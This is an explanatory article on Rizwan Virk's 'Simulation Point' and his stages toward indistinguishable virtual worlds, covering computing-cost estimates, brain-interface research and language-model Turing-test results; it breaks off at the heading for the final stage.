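# Rizwan Virk's Simulation Point: the stage at which a civilization can build simulations indistinguishable from reality

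## What the Simulation Point is

The Simulation Point is a hypothetical level of technology at which a civilization can build virtual worlds and inhabitants that are indistinguishable from real ones. The term comes from Rizwan Virk's *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a 2019 book for general readers. Virk is a video game developer and investor who founded Play Labs, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for young game companies. He later taught at Arizona State University.

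The book's main question is whether we already live in such a world. Kirkus Reviews' *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a review of the first edition, quotes Virk asking whether we are all characters in a giant online video game, so well rendered that we cannot tell it from physical reality. (Rendering means computing what a virtual world looks like from a given viewpoint.) Virk thinks we probably are, and he draws on computing, quantum physics and religious traditions to argue for it. In Digital Trends' *Are we living in a simulation?*, a 2019 interview, he said that about a third of the book deals with video game technology. That third includes the Simulation Point, which comes at the end of ten stages that run from simple video games to copying minds into computers. Drawing on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Virk reasons that if a civilization can reach the last stage, then some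 civilization probably has, and we are probably inside one of its simulations.

Bayview Books published the first edition in April 2019, and Tarcher Perigee published the second in July 2025. Virk says the second edition has more than 100 pages of new and edited material, most of it prompted by progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and virtual reality since the first.

### The ping-pong table

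Virk traces the idea to a game of table tennis. He gives the fullest account in *The Simulated Multiverse* (2021). In 2016, having just sold a game company, he visited a startup in Marin County, near San Francisco, that was making virtual reality sports games. In an almost empty room, he put on a headset and saw a table, an opponent, and a paddle where his hand was holding the controller. After a few minutes of play, he went to put the paddle down on the virtual table and lean on the table himself. The controller fell to the floor, and he nearly fell too.

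Virk discussed this with Brian Keating in *MIT Simulation Scientist Says The Matrix Is REAL!*, an Into the Impossible podcast about the new edition. He credited the physics engine, the software that works out how the ball flies and bounces, rather than the graphics, which he called "terrible". The game responded to his movements so accurately that he felt he was hitting a real ball.

That experience fits Virk's 2019 view of the problem. He argued in *What would it take to build a Matrix-level simulation of reality?* that the main thing missing is a better interface, rather than sharper images. The interface would have to immerse a person completely and record the person's responses in real time. His model is *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which Neo, an office worker, learns that his whole world is computer-generated. Neo's body lies in a pod, and a cable into his brain delivers the images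 and picks up his reactions.

The ping-pong game is weaker evidence than it sounds that a virtual world can pass for a real one. Virk knew he was wearing a headset, and he tried to put his paddle down on the virtual table out of habit. Later that year he stood on a virtual ledge above a chasm and was afraid to step sideways, although he knew there was no chasm. In *Reality+*, a book about virtual worlds, the philosopher Chalmers (2022) describes the same terror on a virtual plank over a canyon. A simulation can make people react as if it were real even when they know it isn't.

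### How the definition grew

In 2019 Virk defined the Simulation Point as the theoretical point at which we can create "virtual worlds indistinguishable from physical reality". That definition covers only the worlds. His 2022 Scientific American article, *The Metaverse Is Coming*, also includes the AI characters in them. It describes a point at which we can no longer distinguish our virtual worlds from the physical one, or their AI characters from real humans. In *Is reality just a simulation?*, written in 2025 to accompany the second edition, Virk says the worlds must be indistinguishable from physical reality and must contain "AI beings that are indistinguishable from biological beings".

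A civilization that could simulate perfect scenery but only unconvincing characters would have reached the Simulation Point under Virk's first wording, but not under the two later ones. His stages for reaching that point changed less than the definition did, because the 2019 list already included AI characters, followed by downloadable consciousness, the copying of a mind into a computer. The later wordings bring the definition into line with those stages.

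The three versions also differ in a smaller way. The 2019 and 2025 versions define the Simulation Point by what a civilization can do, while the 2022 version defines it by what happens to people, who lose the ability to tell one world from another. Rose (2026), in *The Reality of Illusion*, reads it the second way, as an approaching time when people lose track of which things are real and which are virtual. The first reading is safer because a civilization could have the technology and choose not to build anything with it, which matters to any argument about how many simulated worlds exist.

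Virk also calls the Simulation Point "a kind of technological singularity". A technological singularity usually means a hypothetical moment when AI matches human intelligence and can design smarter versions of itself. Both are technological thresholds that are supposed to matter more than the steps before them. However, an AI that designs a better AI speeds up its own development, whereas a convincing virtual world does not by itself produce a more convincing one. An AI singularity would also change what happens afterwards, while Virk cares about the Simulation Point chiefly for what it would imply about the world we are in now.

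Virk says he coined the term "simulation point". Vice's *Simulated Worlds Will Soon Be Indistinguishable From Reality*, which covers a London talk by the simulation engineer Andy Fawkes, uses "simulation singularity" for much the same idea, the moment when a simulated world becomes indistinguishable from reality.

Virk also uses the term "Great Simulation", which is easy to confuse with "Simulation Point". It refers to an all-encompassing simulated world, either one we might build or the one we may be living in. Virk's articles use "Simulation Point", without "Great", for the level of technology. According to one endorsement in Rightsdesk's *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a trade listing for the second edition, Virk maps a road to a future Simulation Point, at which we could create a Great Simulation of our own.

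### Indistinguishable to whom, and by what test

Virk's definition leaves both questions open, and the stock examples differ. Penguin Random House, the publisher of the second edition, illustrates the Simulation Point with two fictional worlds, the Matrix and the OASIS from *Ready Player One*. People knowingly enter the OASIS by putting on a headset and touch-sensitive gloves, whereas Neo grew up in the Matrix without knowing it was a simulation.

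A player who remembers putting on a headset will not mistake the game for the physical world, however good the game becomes. For this player, "indistinguishable" can only mean that if they woke up in one of the two worlds with no hint as to which, they could do no better than guess. That standard is hard to meet because the player has a lifetime of experience of the physical world to compare with. Present equipment is nowhere near meeting it. Chalmers pointed out in 2022 that users could not touch virtual surfaces, smell virtual flowers or taste virtual wine, though he guessed that indistinguishable virtual worlds would arrive within a century.

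Neo is easier to convince in one respect, because he has nothing to compare his world with. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that our brains regularly produce dreams that convince us, even though we have plenty of experience of being awake. A simulated person may never have experienced anything except the simulation. That person might accept colours or textures that a visitor would reject within a minute. But the simulation has to stay convincing for a whole life, not just for an afternoon.

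Visitors differ from residents in that they remember life outside the simulation, but it might be possible to tamper with that memory. Chalmers cites an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a boy puts on a helmet, lives fifty-five years as a man named Roy, dies, and comes out a moment later as himself. He was a resident during his life as Roy. If a builder could suspend a visitor's memories, the simulation would not need to pass the blind comparison.

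If Neo had worked in a physics laboratory instead of a software company, his instruments might have detected a flaw that his senses missed. In Nautilus' interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers allows that a simulation built on approximations might be detectable this way, if the laws of physics turned out to hold only roughly. Physicists have proposed one such test, which looks for traces of an underlying grid in the distribution of very energetic cosmic rays. No test of this kind could detect a perfect simulation, which would reproduce the physics exactly, and Chalmers calls such a simulation indistinguishable "almost by definition".

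Bostrom thinks builders could manage with much less. They could leave out whatever is very small or very far away and fill in the details only when somebody looks or runs an experiment, much as a game computes only the part of the world the player can see. If someone noticed a mistake, the builders could edit that person's memories, or go back to a saved state and run the scene again. This would make the Simulation Point much easier to reach, but it also changes what "indistinguishable" means. People in such a simulation could find differences from reality, but the builders would keep them from remembering what they found.

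The third example, a character born inside the simulation, reveals an ambiguity in the newer half of the definition. Suppose Neo has a neighbour who is purely a program. To convince Neo, the neighbour only has to behave like a person in every respect, whether or not it feels anything. But the world can seem real to the neighbour only if the neighbour has experiences.

Virk's phrase "indistinguishable from biological beings" could mean that simulated beings behave like biological ones, or that they also have conscious experience. He is measuring behaviour when he cites chatbots that have passed the Turing test (a test of whether a machine's conversation can pass for a human's) as progress towards the Simulation Point. But he also includes downloadable consciousness among the steps towards it, so he seems to require experience too.

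### The simulation hypothesis in its two versions

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we live in is a computer simulation. Virk (2025) notes in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative* that Bostrom gave this name to the last of the three possibilities in his argument. Virk uses it more broadly, for any way in which the physical world might be a virtual one inside a larger reality. He broke the claim into four steps for Keating, each of which a listener could accept or reject: the world consists of information, something keeps computing that information, the result is rendered for us so that it looks physical, and the whole thing is a hoax with a purpose. He also said on Into the Impossible that people can take the hypothesis as anything from a metaphor to a literal statement about a computer. The Simulation Point is relevant to the literal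 reading, which requires hardware to run the simulation.

Virk divides the simulation hypothesis into two versions. In the NPC version, we are like non-player characters, the game characters controlled only by code, and our minds exist only in the simulation. In the RPG version, named after role-playing games, we are players who exist outside the simulation and are connected to characters inside it, like Neo in *The Matrix*. Virk treats the two versions as ends of a spectrum, and a single world can contain both kinds of inhabitant. Chalmers makes a similar distinction in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, where Neo is a "biosim", a biological being connected to a simulation, and his enemy Agent Smith is a "pure sim".

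Virk's emphasis has changed over time. In 2019 he told Digital Trends that the basic idea is that we are players in a very sophisticated online game. In 2022 he wrote in Scientific American that most of us, statistically speaking, would be AI characters.

The choice matters because the two versions require different technology. The RPG version requires an interface with a living brain that can deliver a whole world to the player and read the player's intentions. Its players must also have forgotten entering the simulation or never have known life outside it. It does not require artificial minds that have experiences, because the players already have their own and the other characters only need to behave convincingly. The 2019 definition comes close to describing this version, since it mentions worlds but not characters.

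The NPC version needs no interface, because there is no body outside the simulation to connect. Simulating the scenery may also take less computation. Bostrom observes that when the observers' brains are part of the simulation, the builders can read their mental states directly and predict when their attention will shift. If a player's brain were outside, the builders would presumably have only what the interface picks up. The NPC version does require that programs can have experiences, because we have them and would be programs ourselves. Barta, discussing Chalmers's views, quotes him as saying that if simulations cannot be conscious, our own consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis "from the start".

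So one version can fail without ruling out the other. Chalmers (2024), replying to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, addresses separate objections to each, one to biological beings connected to a simulation and others to the idea that a computer could simulate a humanlike brain.

The difference also affects how Virk uses Bostrom. Virk treats the ability to run what Bostrom calls ancestor simulations, which re-create a civilization's own past, as "approximately similar" to the Simulation Point. But the people in an ancestor simulation are conscious. If a civilization could build flawless scenery and characters that nobody could tell from human beings by talking to them, it would have reached the Simulation Point as far as behaviour goes, but it might still be unable to run an ancestor simulation.

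## Stages 0 to 6: building a world that looks and feels real

Most of Virk's road is about scenery. Artificial characters come ninth and copied minds tenth, and everything up to stage 6 concerns the world that they, or we, would inhabit. In 2019 Virk set out the stages and dated them as follows:

| Stage | Technology | Virk's dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text adventures | 1970s–1980s |
| 1 | Graphical arcade games | 1970s–1980s |
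| 2 | Graphical role-playing games | 1980s |
| 3 | 3D online role-playing games and virtual worlds | 1990s–2000s |
| 4 | Immersive virtual reality | 2010s–2020s |
| 5 | Augmented and mixed reality with photorealistic images | 2020s |
| 6 | 3D printing and light-field displays | 2010s–2020s |
| 7 | Mind interfaces | 2020s–? |
| 8 | Implanted memories | 2030s–? |
| 9 | AI and non-player characters | 2020s–2100? |
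| 10 | Downloadable consciousness | 2040s–2100? |
| 11 | Simulation Point | 2100–? |

The table has twelve rows because it includes text adventures and the Simulation Point itself, which Virk leaves out of his count of ten stages. The question marks begin at stage 7, where the technology has to interact directly with the brain. By 2025 Virk judged that we were "more than two-thirds of the way" along.

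### From text to headsets

Colossal Cave Adventure, a 1970s game, had no pictures. The player typed a command such as "go north", and the program printed a description of the next cave. Zork and its sequels worked the same way. Players had to imagine the place, as Virk recalled on Into the Impossible, but the computer kept a record of it. A player could leave a lamp behind, come back, and find it in the same spot. Every later stage depends on this kind of record, which exists whether or not anyone draws a picture from it.

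Pong and Space Invaders (stage 1) added graphics, redrawn fast enough to respond to the player at once, but without letting the player explore. Virk remembers playing Pole Position, a racing game with a mountain on the horizon, and wondering what was behind the mountain. King's Quest and The Legend of Zelda (stage 2) combined graphics with exploration, so the player could send a character on quests through a drawn world. Virk thinks progress toward the Simulation Point really starts with these games, although their worlds were flat and held only one player.

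Stage 3 added 3D graphics and multiplayer worlds. Virk compares the film Toy Story (1995), in which a single frame took many hours to render, with the game Doom (1993), which redrew its corridors as the player moved. Doom looked far cruder because it had to draw each frame in a fraction of a second. Online games such as World of Warcraft then put millions of people into shared worlds. A central server stores the state of the world and exchanges information with each player's computer, which draws that player's view.

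A virtual reality headset (stage 4) replaces everything the wearer sees. In 2019 Virk noted that companies were already developing, and in many cases selling, the touch-sensitive gloves, body suits and treadmills that go with headsets in *Ready Player One*. Augmented reality (stage 5) adds virtual objects to the wearer's real surroundings. This is harder in one way, because a virtual cup on a real table looks wrong if its shadow falls differently from the shadows around it. A simulated world needs the photorealism of stage 5, but not the mixing of virtual objects with real ones.

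### Does a simulated world need stage 6?

Stage 6 combines two largely unrelated technologies, light field displays and 3D printing. A light field is the amount of light traveling in each direction through each point in a region. A display that reproduced one would give each eye its own view and let it focus near or far, as it does when looking at a real object, without a headset. Virk compares this to the holodeck, the room in Star Trek that produces lifelike scenes. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital design. Virk's examples include a one-third-scale Aston Martin and, in a talk covered by VentureBeat's *The road to the simulation point*, guitars and blood vessels.

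A simulated world needs neither 3D printing nor light-field displays. A printed guitar adds nothing to a virtual world because it is ordinary matter in the builder's own. A light-field display would help visitors who still use their own eyes, but in Virk's next stage, images go straight to the brain. In the NPC version, nobody has eyes outside the simulation.

Virk seems to include printing for another reason. In the same talk he described it as "creating objects from information", which suits his view of physics, that physical things consist of information. But a civilization could reach the Simulation Point without building a 3D printer, so the number of stages we have completed is a poor measure of how far we have to go.

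### Rendering only what someone observes

Virk told Digital Trends that computers in the 1980s and early 1990s could not have rendered a world like World of Warcraft, and that such worlds relied on techniques for rendering "just what the character sees". Every version of the simulation hypothesis can use the same approach.

A game stores the world as compact descriptions. A wall may be a few triangles with a picture of bricks stretched over them, and a forest may be only a rule for placing trees. For each frame, the program works out where the player is and which way they are looking. It drops whatever lies outside the view or behind something solid, swaps distant objects for cruder models, and computes colours for the rest. The stored description doesn't change when the player looks away, so the wall is still there when they look back.

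Suppose a game has 1,000 rooms with 1,000 objects in each, and updates the picture 60 times a second. Updating everything would take 60 million object updates a second. If the game updates only the rooms that players are in, one player needs 60,000 updates a second, and ten players in different rooms need 600,000, or 1 percent of the total. The work grows with the number of players, and a million more empty rooms would add very little.

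A program can also put off calculating events that nobody sees until the results are needed, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Virk's example is FarmVille, a farming game that works out what happened to a player's crops when the player next logs in. Similarly, if a candle in an empty room burns down by a centimetre an hour and the player returns after three hours, the program can subtract three centimetres once instead of updating the candle 648,000 times, at 60 updates a second.

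This saving shrinks when things affect one another. If the candle was next to a curtain, the program has to compute whether the house caught fire, and whether a player in the next street should have smelled smoke an hour ago.

Virk suspects that nature works like a game in this respect. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, until a measurement gives a single result. This looks to Virk like rendering on demand. But a game doesn't have to draw a room while no player is there, whereas the possibilities in a superposition affect what later measurements find, so a program would have to keep track of all of them. On an ordinary computer, this takes more memory than tracking one definite state, which makes superposition an odd way to save resources.

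### What the computing would cost

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) relied on the same kind of shortcut. He accepted that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible" without new physics, and he estimated the computing power needed to simulate the people instead.

He gave two figures for a human brain. One, scaled up from a well-understood circuit in the retina, is about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The other, based on the number of connections between brain cells and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so supplying them adds little. Bostrom then multiplied by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and got 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The multiplication actually gives about ten times as much.)

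A computer with the mass of a large planet, built from designs that engineers had already sketched, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that it could simulate the whole of human history in one second using less than a millionth of its capacity. He made a multiplication error, and the correct figure is up to about fifteen millionths. The error doesn't matter much to his argument, which he says could tolerate one of several orders of magnitude.

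The estimate is weaker for the surroundings, because Bostrom gives no figure for them. He assumes the builders would leave out or compress whatever nobody examines closely, such as the inside of the Earth. The exception is devices that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results we can check. The main example is a computer, which the builders might have to simulate down to its individual logic elements. He notes that as we build more and faster computers, simulating them might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

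In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) calculates the energy needed to simulate the physical world itself. He starts from the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits how much information the region can hold. The limit is roughly one bit for each square with sides of 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres, the Planck length. Vazza takes this maximum as the amount a full simulation must store. He then applies the thermodynamic rule that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat that depends on the temperature. He assumes a computer as cold as empty space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, in a universe with the same physics as ours.

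| What is simulated | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it once (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs of energy (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), far too little to simulate a copy of itself. To simulate the Earth in full detail, the builders would have to convert an entire globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars, into energy. They would need about the same amount again for every time step.

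Vazza bases the reduced Earth's level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass right through the planet. Detectors have recorded neutrinos so energetic that their wavelength is only 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, and he reasons that a coarser simulation would conflict with those observations. Encoding this Earth would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and he grants that an advanced civilization might manage this.

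Vazza rules out the reduced Earth because the simulation would run too slowly. Light crosses that tiny distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so every simulated second needs more than 10³¹ steps. Even if the computer were a black hole, the fastest that physics allows, one simulated second would take at least 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.3 million years. (He gives the figure as 14 million years in his preprint, a unit conversion error.) At a lower working temperature, each simulated second would take about 100 million years.

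A player connected from outside would notice the slowdown, but characters inside the simulation would not, because their thoughts would slow down along with everything else. Even at the faster rate, simulating one of their days would take about eight times the present age of the universe.

These figures depend heavily on the time step. Vazza also tries 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval ever measured directly. A simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and about three hours, which is hundreds of billions of times faster. He still rejects the idea, because a microscopic black hole would need a steady power supply comparable to the output of a quasar, one of the brightest objects in the universe.

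Bostrom replied that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation, Vazza among them, "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, Frontiers in Physics. In their summary, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza estimated what simulating a physical world would require, while Bostrom's argument only requires convincing experiences.

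They are right about the neutrinos. Physicists see only flashes of light in a detector, not the neutrino crossing the planet, so the builders would only have to produce believable flashes. Vazza allows something similar in a footnote, where his simulator uses a modest amount of computing to feed astronomers fake data about the rest of the universe, but he does not extend this to experiments on Earth. According to Simulism, he argues that keeping many people's experiences consistent would "quickly escalate" to a planet-sized calculation once those people started doing experiments. The computing required would certainly rise, for the same reason that the candle near the curtain needs more of it, but not necessarily to 10⁵¹ bits. Vazza (2026) responded to the commentary in a social media post, saying he stood by his view.

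### Virk's reply to the cost objection

Virk answers this kind of objection in general terms. On *Into the Impossible*, he said that people in the 1980s would have called *World of Warcraft* impossible because it had too many pixels to keep track of, but programmers later found ways to track only some of them. He also recalled a warning at Intel that its chips would soon run hotter than the sun, a problem that more efficient designs prevented. He also argues that we cannot know what lies outside our simulation, just as Mario could not describe the physics outside his game.

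The first answer works against estimates that multiply up from the number of particles in the universe. Optimization can greatly reduce the number of operations, but the remaining ones are still subject to physical limits, and Virk does not estimate how many would remain. Intel's engineers solved a design problem, and thermodynamic limits are harder to overcome.

Vazza concedes much of the second answer. He generated a million imaginary universes in which six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, varied over forty orders of magnitude. In some of them, simulating the reduced Earth in real time would take roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, but their constants were very different from ours. He thinks we cannot work out anything about universes with entirely different laws, and he illustrates this with Pac-Man instead of Mario.

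However, unknown physics only helps someone who is simulating us. It can't help us reach the Simulation Point, because our computers have to obey our physics. Appealing to it also weakens Virk's reason for thinking that we are simulated, which is that our technology is progressing so well. If the builders' physics is nothing like ours, better headsets here are little evidence of what the builders can do.

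### Where the technology stands

Pictures on screens have advanced the most. Virk told Keating that the city in The Matrix Awakens, a 2021 demonstration by Epic Games, was hard to distinguish from a real one, although the characters "weren't quite there yet". Zhong's Cambridge thesis, *Path from Photorealism to Perceptual Realism*, describes photorealism, where a picture could pass for a photograph, as mature and already in wide industrial use. The Simulation Point requires perceptual realism, where a scene could pass for a real place, which the thesis describes as the next big challenge for computer graphics.

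In a 2024 opinion piece, ISPR's *25 years later, 'The Matrix' is less sci-fi than tech reality*, Virk took Apple's Vision Pro headset, released that year, as a sign that we could reach the Simulation Point "very soon". The headset can place realistic-looking objects in the wearer's room, which is roughly what stage 5 calls for, and it arrived in the decade Virk had given. But the wearer can't pick up a virtual cup and feel its weight.

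Light-field displays are further behind. NVIDIA's list of its research, *VR, AR and Display Technology*, includes 2025 work on showing detailed 3D scenes on these displays in real time, so engineers were still working on the basics. Virk's table puts stage 6 in the 2010s and 2020s, but the text of the same article gives a later estimate that looks more plausible. There he expected realistic holograms without headsets "within a decade or two", which would mean 2029 to 2039.

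The table has no row for AI-generated worlds. Virk now counts Google's Veo as progress because it makes realistic video with speaking actors from a written prompt, but a viewer can only watch the result. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, lets a user move around in a generated world in real time. It produces each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, without a stored 3D model of the place. This takes rendering on demand further than an ordinary game does, since what is behind a door may not exist in any form until the user opens it. At launch, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, whereas Zork could keep track of objects such as a lamp for the whole game.

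## Stages 7 to 10: reaching the brain and making minds

The last four stages concern the minds in a virtual world. Stages 7 and 8 would connect a living brain to the simulation, and stages 9 and 10 would produce inhabitants with no body outside it.

### Why a better picture is not enough

Gloves can add touch to a headset and a treadmill can add walking, but each device supplies only one sensation, and many others are missing, such as heat, taste, balance and the weight of a cup. All of these depend on signals that reach the brain, so a device that could write such signals directly might supply every one of them. That is why Virk thinks the interface is a bigger obstacle than image resolution.

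Besides carrying signals in both directions, the interface would have to block movement and sensation in the player's real body. If Neo decides to run, his legs must stay still in the pod, and he must not feel the pod around him.

While we dream, the brain similarly paralyses most of our muscles and blocks much of the input from our senses. In the talk VentureBeat covered, Virk said the technology for the Simulation Point already exists in biological form, because it runs every night when we dream. But a dreaming brain makes up its own scenes, while an interface would have to impose scenes somebody else chose and keep them consistent with what the other players see.

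Only the RPG version of the simulation hypothesis needs such an interface.

### Stage 7: reading from the brain and writing to it

Virk's 2019 evidence for reading the brain was a 2011 experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which Shinji Nishimoto, Jack Gallant and colleagues reconstructed film clips from the brain activity of people watching them. They scanned three people for hours while showing them film trailers. The scanner tracked blood flow, which rises where brain cells are active. The team used these scans to build a model of each person's visual cortex that predicted how it would respond to any given clip.

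They then worked backwards from brain scans to video. They ran about 5,000 hours of YouTube video through the model, found the hundred short clips whose predicted responses best matched a new scan, and averaged them. This produced a blurry moving picture that often had roughly the right shapes in the right places.

Virk fairly describes these pictures as low-resolution versions of what people had watched. But the researchers estimated each picture from a library of other videos rather than extracting it from the person's brain, and each model worked for only one person. Virk also suggested that we might soon record dreams. That would be a further step, because the researchers had trained their models on people who were awake and looking at a screen. Later systems produce much sharper pictures by passing the scans to an AI image generator, but some of the detail comes from the generator rather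 than the scans.

Implanted electrodes can read brain activity much faster than a scanner. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak through a computer using 256 electrodes in his brain. The system got up to 97 percent of his words right.

Writing to the brain is much further behind. Virk cited an experiment by the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon in which three people played a game like Tetris together, which he called "an electronic form of telepathy". *BrainNet* (2018) reports that two players, the senders, could see the falling block and the gap below it. The third, the receiver, could not see the gap and had to decide whether to rotate the block.

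Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights, which flickered 17 and 15 times a second. The flicker shows up in the electrical activity of the visual cortex, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which light the sender was looking at. The computer passed the answer to the receiver by firing a magnetic pulse, a thousandth of a second long, at the back of the receiver's head. A strong enough pulse makes a person see a brief flash, which meant "rotate"; no flash meant "don't". The receiver answered with the same flickering lights, and a second round gave the senders a chance to correct a mistake. Five groups of three made the right choice about 81 percent of the time.

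The equipment detected where the senders were looking, not their thoughts about a Tetris block, and the receiver got one yes or no from each sender. For safety, the researchers left eight seconds between pulses, which limits the link to an eighth of a bit per second. Bostrom estimates that all the senses together carry about 100 million bits per second, or 800 million times as much.

*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the Tetris game as its example of a network of brains, and predicts that faster wireless networks will be the key to building more. But the slow step is getting a single flash into someone's brain, which faster wireless wouldn't speed up.

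Implants can send more information to the brain than a magnetic pulse can. In 2021, researchers in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could see patterns of dots and recognise some letters. That is a remarkable result for a blind person, but it is far less detail than a simulated city street would need. Virk said in a 2025 podcast interview, The Jordan Harbinger Show's *The Real Mysteries of the Simulation Hypothesis*, that we are starting on brain interfaces but haven't mastered them.

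### Stage 8: implanted memories

Virk's eighth stage includes both false memories of events and ready-made skills, like the kung fu that Neo learns in seconds. To add a memory, an engineer would have to know how a particular brain stores memories of that kind and change the right connections without damaging other memories that use the same cells.

Virk starts with the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients during surgery in the mid-20th century. Some reported hearing a familiar song or reliving a scene. This happened to only about 8 percent of the patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated, and at most the results show that a current can set off an existing memory.

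The 2013 mouse experiment at MIT comes closer to what Virk needs. Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used mice with an added gene that made recently active brain cells sensitive to light. A drug in the food kept the gene switched off until the researchers wanted it. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers took away the drug and let a mouse explore a harmless box, A. The cells in its hippocampus that were active there became sensitive to light.
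2. They restored the drug and put the mouse in a different box, B. There they gave it electric shocks to the feet while shining light into its hippocampus, which reactivated the cells from box A.
3. They put the mouse back in box A. It froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there. It didn't freeze in an unfamiliar third box.

The mouse behaved as if it remembered a shock in box A. It had visited box A and had felt the shocks, so the researchers combined two real experiences into a false memory and did not write a new scene into the brain. Their main evidence of what the mouse remembered was that it froze, and freezing doesn't show whether the memory had any detail.

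Virk got two smaller points wrong. He said the team made the discovery while researching Alzheimer's disease, but the study was about false memories, and the laboratory turned to Alzheimer's later. He also said that the false memories had the same neural structure as real ones, but the researchers found that false and genuine fear memories produced similar activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

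A better example for Virk appeared in spring 2019, around the time his book came out. Gisella Vetere, Paul Frankland and colleagues in Toronto stimulated the nerve endings that respond to one particular smell in mice, together with a pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real smell, although they had never smelled it before or received a shock. The whole experience was artificial, but it created only a single association, "this smell is bad", in animals with altered genes and optical fibres in their brains. Virk told the audience at the VentureBeat talk that we can't yet implant memories.

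He also mentioned an experiment in which researchers recorded the brain waves of expert pilots and "beamed those signals in" to students, who then learned faster. This sounds like a 2016 study by HRL Laboratories in California, which some news reports compared to *The Matrix*. Novices in that study practised in a flight simulator while a weak, steady current passed through their scalps. A steady current might make a brain more ready to learn, but it can't transmit an expert's knowledge of how to land a plane.

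A simulation may not need this stage. Players in the RPG version have to forget that they entered the game, which means blocking memories rather than adding them. Characters in the NPC version are already data, so the builders can write any past for them.

### Stage 9: artificial characters

Stage 9 requires characters who behave like people for as long as anyone interacts with them. In 2019 Virk wrote that game characters could not yet pass the Turing test. He cited chess and Go programs that beat people, faked photographs, and a virtual newsreader at China's Xinhua news agency as signs of progress, but none of these could hold a conversation.

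Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, changed this within a few years. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had participants chat for five minutes with either a person or a program and then say which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

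The following year the same researchers ran a harder version, closer to Turing's original. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person, so a program that was impossible to tell apart would win half the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report these results:

| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
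|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a humanlike character | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when it was told to play a character, but only 36 percent of the time when it wasn't. The low score for GPT-4o, a far more capable program than ELIZA, also suggests that judges were reacting to style as much as to intelligence. An ordinary chatbot is easy to recognize because it is polite and well informed.

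Virk is therefore right that AI has passed the Turing test, if the test is five minutes of typing. He thinks the Simulation Point needs more, and in the second edition of his book he proposes a "Metaverse Turing Test", or "Virtual Turing Test". As he explained on The Jordan Harbinger Show, you enter a virtual world with two other characters, one controlled by a person and one by AI. The three of you do whatever people do there, and the AI passes if you can't tell which one it is. On the podcast *Makes Sense* in March 2026, he suggested spending about an hour together, perhaps jumping off a building into a swimming pool or flying a hang glider. You could also watch the other two interact.

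Before Virk, Neumann (2009) proposed in *Variations of the Turing Test* running a Turing test in Second Life, an online world where people meet as animated characters. Virk's version is stricter than a text chat in ways that matter for a simulation, because the AI has to move a body, react in time when somebody throws it a ball, and remember what the group did forty minutes ago. Virk said on *Makes Sense* that AI couldn't quite pass such a test yet but probably would soon.

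Developers have already built parts of such a character. Virk describes a version of The Matrix Awakens in which someone connected the people on the street to a language model. A player told them they were in a simulation, and some dismissed the idea while others were curious. Knabe and Harth (2025) built a virtual train compartment where a visitor plays Genghis Khan and language models play the other passengers, including Aristotle and Cleopatra. The AI passengers try to work out which passenger is human. The setting suits the technology because the characters have little to do except sit and talk.

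Virk also mentions a Stanford and Google experiment in which AI characters lived in a small simulated town called Smallville. There were 25 characters, though he remembers about a hundred. They spread news of a Valentine's Day party and turned up for it, the kind of behaviour among characters that the Metaverse Turing Test would test for.

His other evidence is weaker. He argues that some of us already can't distinguish AI from humans, because people fall in love with chatbots. But people who sign up for an AI companion usually know what it is, so their attachment shows that people can care about a character without mistaking it for a human.

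Even the stricter test measures only behaviour, not experience.

### Stage 10: downloadable consciousness

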